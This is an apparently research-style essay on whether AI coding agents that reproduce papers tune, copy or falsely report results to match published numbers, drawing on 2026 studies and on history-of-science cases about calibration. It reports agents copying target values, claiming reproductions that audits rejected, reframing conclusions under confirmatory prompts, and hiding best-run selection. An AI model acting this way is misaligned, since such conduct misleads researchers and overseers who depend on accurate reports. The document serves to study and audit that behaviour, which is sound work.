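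One possible reason for the difference is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which reasoning about the reward competes with habits that score well without it. Training on more diverse tasks makes the reasoning more likely to prevail over the habits in this model, even if it is rare at the start. Reproduction tasks drawn from thousands of papers would be very diverse. Working out which number the grader will check and steering towards it would help with all of them, whereas a trick that fits one paper's data would be useless for the next.

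Researchers are beginning to measure such pressures directly. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which are now mostly qualitative. A developer could apply the same approach to a match reward by planting wrong targets in some training tasks and counting how often the model tunes its results as training continues.

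## The case for checking work against a published number

An agent that ignores published numbers can spend a whole run building on its own mistake. Salunkhe and colleagues describe an agent that had to rebuild a classification method without the original code. The original paper reported accuracies of 61.4% for a simple baseline and 65.9% for the new method. The agent's own baseline reached only 54.21%, a clear sign of a fault in its code. It continued anyway, and its version of the full method reached 40.82%.

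The most common error in the benchmark, found in 63 of 400 runs, was that the agent wrote its own version of a method and never checked any part of it against the paper. Successful agents that had to rebuild a component usually did check it. Comparing results with published numbers is an easy way to find such faults, and most of the disagreements it reveals seem to be the reproducer's fault. In 147 runs, the agent failed to check its own version, ran the wrong experiment, or measured the wrong model or dataset. It followed the method and still missed the target in only 76.

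Agents therefore have good reason to suspect their own work first. Suppose that 90% of published targets are right and that half of all first attempts contain a serious bug. Ignoring random variation, an attempt matches only if the target is right and the code has no serious bug, which happens 45% of the time. Of the 55% of attempts that miss, 91% contain a bug and only 18% have a wrong target (9% have both).

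Papers that leave out details are partly to blame, as Kohler and colleagues found. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on one conference's reproducibility programme, notes that people reproduce papers more successfully when the original authors help. It suggests that the field's problem may lie more in reporting than in reproduction, but authors who were confident in their results may also have been more willing to help.

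A disagreement can also mean the reproduction is better than the original. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162. More than once, his version outperformed the published one. Where a paper compared several algorithms, he checked whether at least 90% of the rankings agreed, so a better result did not automatically count as a failure.

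### The experimenters' regress

Checking a method by its result becomes circular when the result is in doubt. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenters' regress. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarizes it as the problem that a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. An agent is in the same position if its only evidence that its code works is that the code produces 82.0%, and its only evidence that 82.0% is correct is that the code produces it.

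Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, illustrates the problem with an old story. A retired captain fires a gun at noon by his watch, which he sets by the watchmaker's clock. The watchmaker sets the clock by the gun, so the two always agree, though both may be wrong.

Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space that Joseph Weber claimed to have detected. Six other experiments found none. Nobody had ever detected such waves, so physicists could not judge a detector by whether it found them. Collins concluded that the scientific community settled the matter by negotiation, in which careers and other interests played a part.

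Allan Franklin replied that physicists had good evidence about which detectors worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he wrote with Slobodan Perovic, Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up. They could not detect the pulses with Weber's method of analysis, and neither could Weber. This kind of test, called calibration, breaks the circle because the evidence that a detector works comes from the pulses and does not depend on whether gravitational waves exist.

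Collins objects that anyone can dispute whether an artificial pulse resembles a real wave, and thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the calibration. He denies having said that the critics were irrational. His objection is logically correct, but people can often test whether the resemblance is close enough. Weber suggested that real pulses might be longer than expected, so his critics searched for long pulses too, and found none. Franklin and Perovic add, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that gravitational waves are an unusual case and that the right calibration is normally obvious. Collins himself describes a laser that was hard to build but easy to test, because a working one could vaporize concrete.

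A dispute from the 1660s shows how agreement between two instruments can mislead. Christiaan Huygens built an air pump based on Robert Boyle's and placed an upturned tube of water inside. The water should have fallen as he pumped out the air, but it stayed up if he had first removed its dissolved air. Huygens came to treat this as a sign of a good pump. Boyle suspected that some air remained and wanted a pressure gauge. The philosopher Nora Boyd recounts in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that Robert Hooke reproduced the effect in London in 1663, but Boyle still wanted the gauge.

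Boyle seems to have been right. In 2015 Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiment and estimated that the old pumps had left more than 15% of normal air pressure, enough to hold up the water. Hooke's result matched Huygens's because their pumps had the same weakness, which a gauge could have revealed.

### What calibration requires of a reproduction

For an agent, calibration means testing its code on a quantity whose value it knows independently of the target. In the image-classification example, it could start with a standard model that many groups have trained on the same images. It would fix its code until that model performed as expected, settle every choice the paper left open, and only then run the new method and report the result. Testing the code on artificial data with a known answer would also work.

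The test must use the same parts of the code as the final experiment, since running a standard model cannot reveal a bug in a component that only the new method has. The published value must also be correct. An agent would have had to make good code worse to match the weak published baselines for film ratings. A baseline from the same paper as the new method is convenient, but any mistake in that paper's evaluation may affect both results.

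Calibration cannot always be completely separated from measurement. In *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Perovic (2017) argues that the two are intertwined at the collider and that Franklin's requirement of independence needs rethinking, though he does not think this makes Collins right.

Isaac describes a case in which calibration exposed a wrong published number. In the 1940s Carl Aslakson was improving a radar surveying system that calculated distances from a signal's travel time and the speed of light. The distances he measured disagreed with ground surveys. He rechecked his equipment and calculations, and only then worked out what speed of light would remove the discrepancy. He got 299,792.4 km/s, about 16 km/s above Birge's recommended value and very close to the modern one. Mary Jane Camplair's separate analysis for the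 Army Map Service gave 299,792.3 km/s.

Camplair also found that the discrepancy varied with distance, as it would if the recommended speed of light were wrong. That value would cause an error of about 16 metres over 300 kilometres but only 5 metres over 100, whereas a constant delay in the equipment would have added the same amount to every distance. Aslakson rightly suspected his own work first, but he could also test it against the surveyed distances, which an agent that has only the target value cannot do.

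### How much a match proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a match should raise confidence in a target. Suppose again that 90% of targets are right, and that the rest are two points too high, as in the image-classification example. With the narrow tolerance of half a point, one try matches a right target 38% of the time and a wrong one 6% of the time. After a match on a single try, the probability that the target is right is

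(0.9 × 0.38) / (0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 0.06) = 0.98

If the agent makes up to fifty independent tries, it almost always matches a right target, but it also matches a wrong one 96% of the time:

(0.9 × 1.00) / (0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.96) = 0.90

The match has added almost nothing to the original 90%. It is informative only if the number of tries is limited or known.

| What the agent reports | Probability that the target is right |
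|---|---|
| A match on its only try | 98% |
| A match within twenty tries | 93% |
| A match within fifty tries | 90% |
| Its first match on the fifth try | 91% |
| Its first match on the tenth try | 56% |

The last row shows why an agent should report its failed tries. The chance of nine misses in a row would be about 1% if the target were right and 57% if it were wrong. The match on the tenth try is evidence for the target, but much weaker than the evidence against it from the nine misses. These figures assume independent tries, and correlated misses would be weaker evidence. A single miss would lower the probability that the target is right only from 90% to 86%, so one failed reproduction is a weak reason to doubt a paper.

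Even a match on the first try proves little if the tolerance is wide. One of the agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested reproduced a technique for training language models. The results were measured in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With the technique, the agent's model scored 24.93, which was within 5% of the published 25.76 and counted as a reproduction. But its model without the technique scored 25.07, which is slightly closer to the published value. The difference between the two models would have been a much better target, because the technique improved perplexity by 0.97 in the paper but by only 0.14 in the reproduction.

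A match also covers only the steps that the agent repeats. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an agent that reproduced a paper's table by recalculating it from saved data. The agent kept checking after the match and found that the code that had generated the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

### Repairing a bug or choosing by the output

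An agent may need many tries because it is fixing real bugs rather than tuning. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a paper that set a parameter called gamma to 0.9, but the released training script never passed this value to the model, which used 0.5 instead. The agent noticed this by reading the code and added the missing setting. It then trained the model five times and got an average score of 98.90, against a target of 98.89.

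Suppose the paper had not given a value for gamma, so that 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 were all defensible. An agent that tried all three and kept the one whose result was closest to 98.89 would be tuning, even though it could end up with the same line of code.

The two cases differ in the reason for the change. The agent could justify its repair to someone who knew neither the target nor the result, because the paper says 0.9 and the code used 0.5. In the invented case, the only reason to choose 0.9 is the output it produces. Even genuine repairs can bias a result, as the technician's did, so the agent has to make the same checks after a match as after a miss.

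Some adjustments are hard to classify. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo used a modern version of Millikan's apparatus to search for quarks, which would carry a third or two-thirds of the electron's charge. At first he found charges of every size. When he moved the metal plates further apart, he found only whole multiples of the electron's charge. He concluded that the apparatus now worked and reported no sign of quarks.

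The sociologist Andrew Pickering saw Morpurgo as adjusting his experiment until it fitted a theory he was willing to accept. Franklin and Perovic reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that experiments since Millikan had firmly established that charges are whole multiples of the electron charge, so an apparatus that could not reproduce this result was faulty. This is a good reason to distrust the first readings, but a weaker reason to stop adjusting once only whole charges appeared, because Morpurgo was looking for a few fractional charges.

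### What a log can reveal

The order of events in a log often lets a reader tell a repair from tuning. In the gamma example, the agent changed the code before its first training run, so it had no output to guide the choice. The order is especially important here because the agent's log has only a short remark at each step instead of its reasoning.

A log like Millikan's notebook can show some of the reasons for excluding data, but not all of them. Boyd, drawing on Franklin's research, discusses 49 droplets that Millikan left out of his 1913 paper even though he probably trusted the apparatus by then. He never calculated a charge for 22 of them, so he could not have rejected those for their values. He excluded two others because of equipment faults and five because he had too few reliable observations. He could have given either reason without knowing the result.

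Millikan rejected another five droplets apparently because of their values, with notes such as "1% low". One further droplet had so many good measurements that he wrote "Publish", but he then calculated a charge about 40% below his other values, wrote "Won't work" and left it out. Goodstein's defence, that the observations were incomplete, does not fit these six. Millikan left out two more droplets for no apparent reason.

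AI systems can help check the much longer logs that agents produce. In an experiment for *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for AI-assisted research, researchers took 50 claims from each of three research agents and inflated 25 of them, then had audit agents look for the errors in the records of the work. In one case, the auditors recovered only 7 of 9 inflated values. Tuned results are probably harder to find because, unlike inflated claims, they agree with the record.

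The log must also be complete. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could rewrite some of the log files, and that they had no check for this. The language model that classified their runs also used the label "eval-protocol-shopping", which suggests an agent trying different evaluation rules, but the researchers later merged that label into their nine categories.

If the log does not show whether an agent followed the paper or tuned its settings, an auditor could test the agent directly. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of past choices and their scores, then swapped the scores and asked for a new decision. Swapping the scores changed the models' decisions, but moving each choice and its score together elsewhere in the record did not. An auditor could swap the results for gamma values of 0.5 and 0.9. An agent following the paper should still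 choose 0.9, while one that was tuning should switch to 0.5. Xu and colleagues did not test this on reproductions, and it would work only if the auditor could still run the same model.

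## Whether seeing the published number changes what agents do

The most direct way to learn whether agents tune their results is to change what they can see and compare what they report. In 2026, researchers did this by hiding the published results, giving agents the original paper, telling them which result to look for, or showing them other agents' reports.

### Hiding the results

Agents in early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system often copied results they could see, so the final version hides the results from every agent. One language model reads the paper and describes the data and methods, with instructions to leave out all numerical results and conclusions. Another step copies the paper's tables and blanks every value and significance star. The agent receives only the description, the blank tables and the original data, and writes a program to fill in each table.

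The paper and its code stayed on the same machine, outside the agents' workspace, so Kohler and colleagues audited every run in two ways. To find leaks, a program checked each file path and web address the agent had opened, and a language model rated the run from clean to severe violation. People inspected the suspicious runs and repeated any in which results had leaked. The second audit searched the agents' code for results typed in as plain numbers rather than calculated from the data.

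For the three best agents, over 85% of the regression coefficients had the same sign as the published ones, and over 70% fell within the published 95% confidence intervals. Agents can therefore get most results roughly right without seeing the published ones. But because no agent in this comparison saw them, the figures don't show how much seeing them would have changed. The evidence of copying in the early versions is a footnote that gives no count.

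Kohler and colleagues also wanted to stop agents from tuning their code to the published results. Neither audit would detect such tuning, so the blank tables had to prevent it.

### The same tasks with and without the paper

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) compared agents that could see the published results with agents that could not. They gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the original data and code from 54 papers. The agents had to answer 221 questions about the results, such as the value of a particular coefficient to three decimal places.

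For 211 of the questions, the researchers had run the original code three times and obtained the published result every time. The results for the other ten could not be reproduced because some of the data were missing. For example, the data released with a study of cheating in online surveys covered its German respondents but not its American ones. The correct answer to a question about the Americans was therefore "No Data", which was given in the question as a possible reply.

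Each agent answered all the questions three times without the paper and three times with it. In further runs, the agents had both the paper and a confirmatory prompt, an instruction to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to those in the paper.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all questions correct | Claude Code, impossible questions correct | Codex, all questions correct | Codex, impossible questions correct |
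|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and confirmatory prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

Without the paper, both agents recognized every question that could not be answered because data were missing. With it, Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of 30 attempts (ten questions, three runs each), and Codex in 3. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. The paper could not replace the missing data, so this is good evidence that seeing a published number changes what an agent reports.

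However, it is evidence of copying rather than tuning. The benchmark could hardly have detected tuning, because the original code already produced the published value for all the other questions. An agent that ran the code faithfully would have given the same answers as one that adjusted it until the numbers matched.

The confirmatory prompt seems to have encouraged copying only in Codex. Among runs that included the paper, Codex gave nine fewer correct answers out of thirty to the impossible questions with this prompt than without it, while Claude Code gave two more. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the prompt made both agents worse, with Claude Code falling from 100% to 70% and Codex from 90% to 60%, but Claude Code's 100% comes from runs without the paper.

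The same prompt also made Codex more persistent. Codex gave no answer to 12.2% of the questions when it had the paper, and the confirmatory prompt reduced this to 0.5%. Its overall accuracy rose because the code could produce a correct answer to most of those questions. Pressure to reach the published result can help an agent that gives up too early, but it can also encourage the agent to invent an answer when it should give up.

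An agent may also know or find a published number that nobody has shown it. Alizadeh and colleagues tested both agents on 28 social-science papers from an older benchmark whose files included the papers' titles and authors. Both answered every question correctly. After the researchers removed the identifying details, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The agents may have remembered or looked up some of the answers, although the identifying details could also have helped them understand the files.

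### Adding the method, then the results

Some of the same researchers ran a second study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), with newer versions of both agents. They asked the agents to reproduce 72 results from a 2014 paper by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan about whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each result included an odds ratio (the size of the effect), a z-score (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) and stars (the level of statistical significance).

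The agents worked with five levels of information. At the lowest level, they had the research question, the data and instructions for constructing the variables. The next levels added the methods text with the regression specification (the variables and the form of the statistical model), then the published results, then the authors' code, and finally the full paper and web access.

Codex matched all three parts of a result 1.1% of the time with what the paper calls "methods only", and 39.4% of the time with the methods and the published results. Claude Code stayed below 1%. Codex's rise probably combines the effects of seeing the specification and seeing the results, because the paper elsewhere uses "methods" for the lowest level, which doesn't include the specification.

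The odds ratios allow a cleaner comparison, because the figures separate those two steps:

| What the agent received | Codex, exact odds ratios | Claude Code, exact odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Data and methods with the specification | 58.1% | 17.2% |
| The same, plus the published results | 56.9% | 14.7% |
| The same, plus the authors' code | 100% | 100% |

Adding the published results did not increase the share of exact odds ratios for either agent. The small declines are probably due to chance, because results varied greatly between runs. Codex's 39.4% came almost entirely from two of five runs, which matched at least 95.8% of the odds ratios and z-scores. Alizadeh and colleagues think that in those two runs Codex may have recovered the calculation and rounding methods of Stata, the statistical program used for the original analysis. Codex could have done this by comparing its output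 with the published values, or by already knowing how Stata works.

The agents could have tuned their analyses to match the published results, because the paper and its supplement did not specify four choices about the data, such as how to treat the code for unstated income. If each choice had two options, there would be only 16 combinations to try, and 72 published results to compare them with. An agent that searched systematically would have had a good chance of finding the right combination. The unchanged odds ratios suggest that the agents seldom did this, or did it badly.

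The agents also seldom copied the published numbers. Claude Code could have matched all 72 results by repeating the table in front of it, but it matched fewer than 1% completely. On the impossible questions, it copied more than a third of the time. It probably copied less here partly because it had the data to calculate its own answer. But a lack of data cannot fully explain copying, since some of Salunkhe and colleagues' agents copied a number even after running the right experiment.

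### Telling the agent what to find

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), by Samuel Asher and colleagues, examines whether agents p-hack, that is, try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. According to a summary by Alizadeh and colleagues, agents usually behave consistently when given ordinary prompts, but their behaviour can change when a prompt presents the search for different specifications as a valid way to explore the data.

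The immigration study tested a prompt of this kind. In an experiment separate from the reproduction, agents designed their own tests of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They had to write a plan before analyzing any data, carry it out, and conclude that the evidence supported the hypothesis, did not support it, or could not test it. The standard instructions mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect, and told agents not to tune their results. The confirmatory version told them to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

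Each agent completed 20 runs with each prompt. A negative estimate favours the hypothesis.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates that were significantly negative | Runs that concluded the hypothesis had support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, standard | 18.7% | 10% |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 90% |
| Codex, standard | 23.4% | 15% |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 25% |

The number of runs in which Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis went from 2 to 18, but its estimates changed much less. The rise from 18.7% to 26.0% is within the uncertainty for 20 runs. Claude Code did change its methods; for example, ordinary linear regression fell from 59.9% to 21.6% of its models. But the new methods gave similar results, and the main change was in how it described them.

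Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules. With the standard prompt, Claude Code stated in 11 of its 20 plans what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being significantly negative. With the confirmatory prompt, it did so in only 8. In most of the runs without a rule, it concluded that the hypothesis had support.

However, the missing rules can explain only part of the change. Eighteen confirmatory runs found support and only 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have found support. With the standard prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Writing a rule in the plan therefore did not prevent the conclusion from changing. Part of the reason may be that Claude Code stopped applying its rules, since the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from ten to two. In another run, it introduced a rule after seeing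 the results and counted 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction as support.

This kind of bias would not help an agent match a numerical target. If a program checks whether the output falls within a fixed tolerance, the agent can affect the result only by changing the number, not by rewording the conclusion. The bias could matter a great deal when the agent itself decides whether a result counts as reproduced, or sets its own acceptance rule.

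Another prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, but didn't tell it what to select. Neither agent's average estimate changed noticeably, and the number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. But Miao and colleagues found that beliefs did change agents' conclusions on almost the same question.

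The designs of the two experiments may explain the difference. The results of Miao and colleagues' agents diverged only once the agents could use earlier results to choose further analyses and pick one to report. In the immigration study, agents had to plan before they saw any results, and the researchers averaged all the estimates from each run. A belief may have little effect until an agent can compare results and choose between them. An agent with a target could do this whenever it could run the experiment more than once.

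### Showing agents the best reports

Gao and Xiao also studied what happens when agents see other agents' answers. Their 150 agents first analyzed the stock-fund data in isolation because agents in trial runs had found and copied one another's outputs.

The agents then revised their work twice. For the first revision, each agent received written comments from two AI reviewers. In response, 42% of agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of their estimates hardly changed. For the second, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports, including their numerical results. Among agents that converged on the same type of measure, the spread of estimates fell by 80% to 99%.

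Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. The clearest evidence comes from trading volume, which agents could measure in dollars or shares. After reading the reports, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The median estimate was a rise of 6.1% a year in dollars but a fall of 4.6% in shares, so switching measures reversed many agents' answers about whether volume rose or fell. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, agents should have moved mainly toward it.

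In the anchoring formula, a fall of 80% to 99% in the spread would correspond to a weight of 0.8 to 0.99 on the published value. But the formula describes an experimenter who adjusts a result towards a number, and many of these agents switched methods instead. For trading volume, agents that used the same measure had agreed closely from the start, so copying the method would have been enough to produce the same number. The experiment shows that published work can strongly influence agents, but it cannot separate the effect of seeing the method from the effect of seeing the result. There was also no correct answer for comparison, so the agents may have converged on a better analysis or a worse one.

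### A test with an altered target

None of these experiments tested agents with a deliberately altered published number, so they cannot show whether an agent will tune its work to match a wrong one.

A misprint in Brady and Finnigan's paper provided a very small natural test. One odds ratio, 1.128, has two stars, but under the paper's own key its z-score of 2.458 should give it only one. Alizadeh and colleagues report that every reproduction disagreed with the published stars for this result, including those by agents with access to the full paper. Their figure of 100% exact matches for those runs evidently leaves out this mismatch. It is only slightly reassuring that the agents did not copy the misprint, because a program normally assigns stars from the z-score, and an agent would have had to override a correct calculation to match the error.

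A clean test would give agents the same paper, data and computing time in four versions that differ only in the target. One version would show the true value, one a higher value and one a lower value, and the last would show none. In the image-classification example, the true accuracy is 80.0% and the altered targets could be 82.0% and 78.0%. The average results might look like this:

| Target shown to the agent | Average accuracy reported (invented figures) |
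|---|---|
| None | 79.6% |
| 80.0% (true) | 80.1% |
| 82.0% (too high) | 80.9% |
| 78.0% (too low) | 79.3% |

If agents follow the anchoring formula, the weight they give to the target is the difference between the two altered groups divided by the difference between their targets:

w = (80.9 − 79.3) / (82.0 − 78.0) = 0.4

The high target raises the average result by 1.3 points compared with no target, but the true target also raises it by 0.5, perhaps because it helps agents notice bugs that lower accuracy. The 1.3-point difference alone is therefore a misleading measure of the pull of a wrong value. Using both a high and a low target makes it easier to separate that pull from the benefit of noticing bugs.

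The test would not need to be very large. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, 50 runs with each target would give w a standard error of 0.05.

An average weight of 0.4 could mean that every agent moves 40% of the way to the target, or that 40% of agents match it exactly and the others ignore it. To distinguish these cases, researchers would also need to count how many results fall within the tolerance of each false target, and compare this with how many fall there by chance when agents see no target. They would also have to check the logs to count copied numbers separately from tuned ones.

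The altered numbers would have to be believable. If the results table gives 82.0% but the abstract still gives 80.0%, the agent may notice the change. The model must also not have seen the original numbers in training, so the paper should be unpublished or newer than the training data. The test should use several sizes of error, including some that an agent could reach through reasonable choices, because a target far outside the range of defensible results would test only whether agents copy.

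Researchers already have most of what they need to test this. Alizadeh and colleagues' benchmark contains results that the original code reproduced exactly in three separate runs, so the true values are known. Kohler and colleagues' system withholds the code, which leaves agents with choices to make. It also produces blank tables that researchers could fill with true or altered values.

Running all four versions before and after training with a match reward would show more than planting wrong targets alone. If the model learns to tune from the reward, w should rise during training, and more results should fall within tolerance of the false targets. If it mainly learns to find bugs, results should become more accurate when the target is true, while w stays about the same.

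## Whether agents report that a result did not reproduce

No one has yet tested agents with false targets, so the closest evidence comes from agents that know the published number and fall short of it. Several projects in 2026 recorded what agents did in this situation, though the projects defined success very differently.

### Claimed and confirmed reproductions

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models, leaving out the leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their cost. Each model attempted each of the 100 papers once and knew the target throughout. The agent gave a machine-readable verdict in 359 of the 400 runs. It claimed a reproduction in 128 of these and made no such claim in the other 231. Agents that know the target therefore often admit that they have not reached it.

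Their claims of success were much less reliable:

| Agent | Reproductions the agent claimed | Reproductions the auditor confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 |
| All four | 128 | 73 |

At least 33 of MiniMax's 43 claims failed the audit, and so did at least 30 of the 66 claims by Qwen and Muse Spark. Together, these failures make up about half of all the claims. DeepSeek, the most successful agent, instead failed to claim at least eight results it had reproduced.

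An agent can falsely report a match without having tuned anything to reach it. For example, it can measure the wrong model by mistake and get a number inside the tolerance.

The 76 faithful misses are more relevant here. They were most common, at 37 of 132 runs, when the original researchers had released their code and data but not the trained model. The agent then had to retrain the model, which gives random variation more chance to change the result. The totals for claimed reproductions cover every kind of failure, so they do not show how many of these 76 misses the agents reported.

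Agents copied the published value less often than they accurately reported a result that did not match it. All nine cases of copying occurred when the agent had the original code, in about 3% of those 268 runs.

### How the auditor traces a number

The auditor, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5, looks for the computation that produced each number in the agent's report. It then checks whether that computation used the method, data and scale that Salunkhe and colleagues had set for the target. If the logs are not enough to check a claim, the auditor writes a short program to recalculate the result from the saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment. A run must score at least 8 out of 10 to count as a reproduction. It scores 0 if the agent copied the number from the paper, typed it into the code or substituted a different quantity.

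Three people divided the runs among themselves and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores. Their F1 score for agreement with the auditor on which runs had reproduced was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. If they had also counted 73 reproductions, the two lists would have had about 60 in common, so 73 is a good estimate but not an exact count.

Finding the right computation matters because agents often report real numbers from the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from papers that nine AI agents had written about open research problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced values.

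Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around a number with the description of its source. Human reviewers agreed with it on 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. But it approved only about a quarter of the numbers it checked, and most of those it did not approve were also genuine, so an auditor that treated every untraceable number as false would wrongly flag many genuine ones.

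Tracing a number to its source is also not enough to detect selection. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study, *InnovationEval*, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. Each reported number came from a real run of the right experiment. The agents mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it.

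### Why agents stop

In *RECLAIM*, failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budgets, which suggests that the agents did not keep tuning until they matched the published result. Across all runs, the agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 available hours of processor time. On the 12 papers with the largest budgets, they used 6.2% of the available time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

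This is evidence against endless tuning, at least in these four models. It is weaker because computing time was not the only limit. An attempt also ended when the agent reached a maximum number of steps or filled the model's working memory. Some tuning also needs little computing time, because an agent can test a finished model under several settings without training it again. Salunkhe and colleagues evaluated existing models without training them on the benchmark's score, so they did not test how rewarding a match would change the models' behavior.

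An agent that stops early gathers less evidence about whether the target is right, even when it reports the miss honestly. If one faithful attempt uses 29% of its budget, it could make two more. In the earlier image-classification example, a single miss would lower the probability that the target is right from 90% to 86%, and three independent misses would lower it to 72%.

Agents can also stop early because their results already agree with the expected ones. Salunkhe and colleagues compare their results with *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs and can test them along the way. In *MirrorCode*, 97.4% of attempts ended before the agent had used half of its budget, and agents submitted their work once the visible tests passed. The technician who measured the density of oil used the same stopping rule. This rule works well when the tests cover everything that matters,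 but any fault the tests miss stays in the program.

### A workflow that requires every target to match

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Atharva Hans and Ilias Bilionis present a workflow that makes it much harder for an agent to stop before its results agree with a paper's. The agent lists the paper's computational claims and turns each into a target. It then writes its own code, without access to the original code, and compares its results with the paper.

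The work counts as complete only if the agent has matched every target and written a report that covers them all. Under the initial prompt, the agent must continue until the work is complete. After each of ten follow-up prompts, it must reopen the work and continue if anything is unfinished. The agent can leave a target unmatched and record why, but the work then counts as incomplete, however good the reason.

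Hans and Bilionis ran the workflow three times on each of four papers, using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. The agents listed 158 targets in total and matched all of them.

The workflow has several safeguards against false matches:

- The agent must record how it will judge each target, including any tolerance, before it judges the result.
- A recorder saves the command, output and timing of each run, and links every accepted result to its code, settings and random seed.
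- Failed runs, and runs that the agent later replaces, stay in the record.
- A program compares the agent's figures with those in the paper to detect direct copies.

Across the twelve attempts, the agents replaced 25 runs. Twenty-one of these were in attempts to reproduce two papers about physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equations of a physical system. In one attempt, the agent replaced 11 of its 71 runs. In each of the other two attempts at the same paper, it made only 12 runs and replaced none.

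Hans and Bilionis explain that agents replaced runs because they had missed a detail of the method, settled a question the paper left open, rejected a choice that at first seemed plausible, or gotten an unstable result. Correcting a missed detail is a repair, but rejecting a plausible choice could be tuning. Someone could check each case using the saved record.

Recording the tolerance first prevents the agent from loosening it after a failure, but not from choosing a loose one at the start. To see how much this mattered, Hans and Bilionis compared 39 numerical results with thresholds they had set themselves from the accuracy reported in the papers. Two results had errors above the threshold: a solution to the Schrödinger equation (4.8%, against a threshold of 1%) and an estimated coefficient in the equations of fluid flow (16.4%, against 10%). The workflow counted both as matches because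 they satisfied the agent's own rule.

The agents also judged the same claims by different rules. An agent might require a number to be close to the published one in one attempt, and in another require only that the results show the same pattern. For the two papers on physics-informed networks, the agents used the same type of rule in all three attempts for only 9 of 19 claims.

Hans and Bilionis did not include any claims they knew to be wrong, so the perfect score does not show whether the workflow would have caught one. The 158 targets cover about 50 distinct claims, because each paper went through the workflow three times. If 5% of such published claims were wrong, the chance that all 50 were right would be only about 8%. Either these papers are more reliable than that, or the agents matched at least one false claim. The papers may well be unusually reliable, since three of them introduced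 widely used methods and Bilionis is a co-author of the fourth.

Many of the numerical claims were also easy to match because they were about the size of an error, and any small enough error would pass. For one coefficient, the three attempts had errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%, all within the 10% threshold. If a paper had overstated its method's error tenfold, the workflow could have matched the claim without anyone noticing the mistake.

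### A contest that rewarded disagreement

In 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv held a contest for people to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine learning conference, using coding agents. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the contest ran from 15 July to 2 August and offered main prizes of $2,000 and $1,000 in computing credits, and a separate $500 prize for the best falsification or negative result. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face instructed the agents to label small-scale tests as "toy" rather than present them as full reproductions, and to explain what had prevented a full test.

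An automated judge read the participants' logbooks and gave a verdict on each claim. A verdict of "verified" or "falsified" earned two points, a toy test earned one, and an inconclusive test earned none. Unlike a reward for matching the paper, this scoring does not penalize an agent that gets a different result and supports it well.

Agents reported many disagreements under these rules. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks about 2,226 papers. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. At least one claim was verified in 51%, and 266 papers were fully reproduced.

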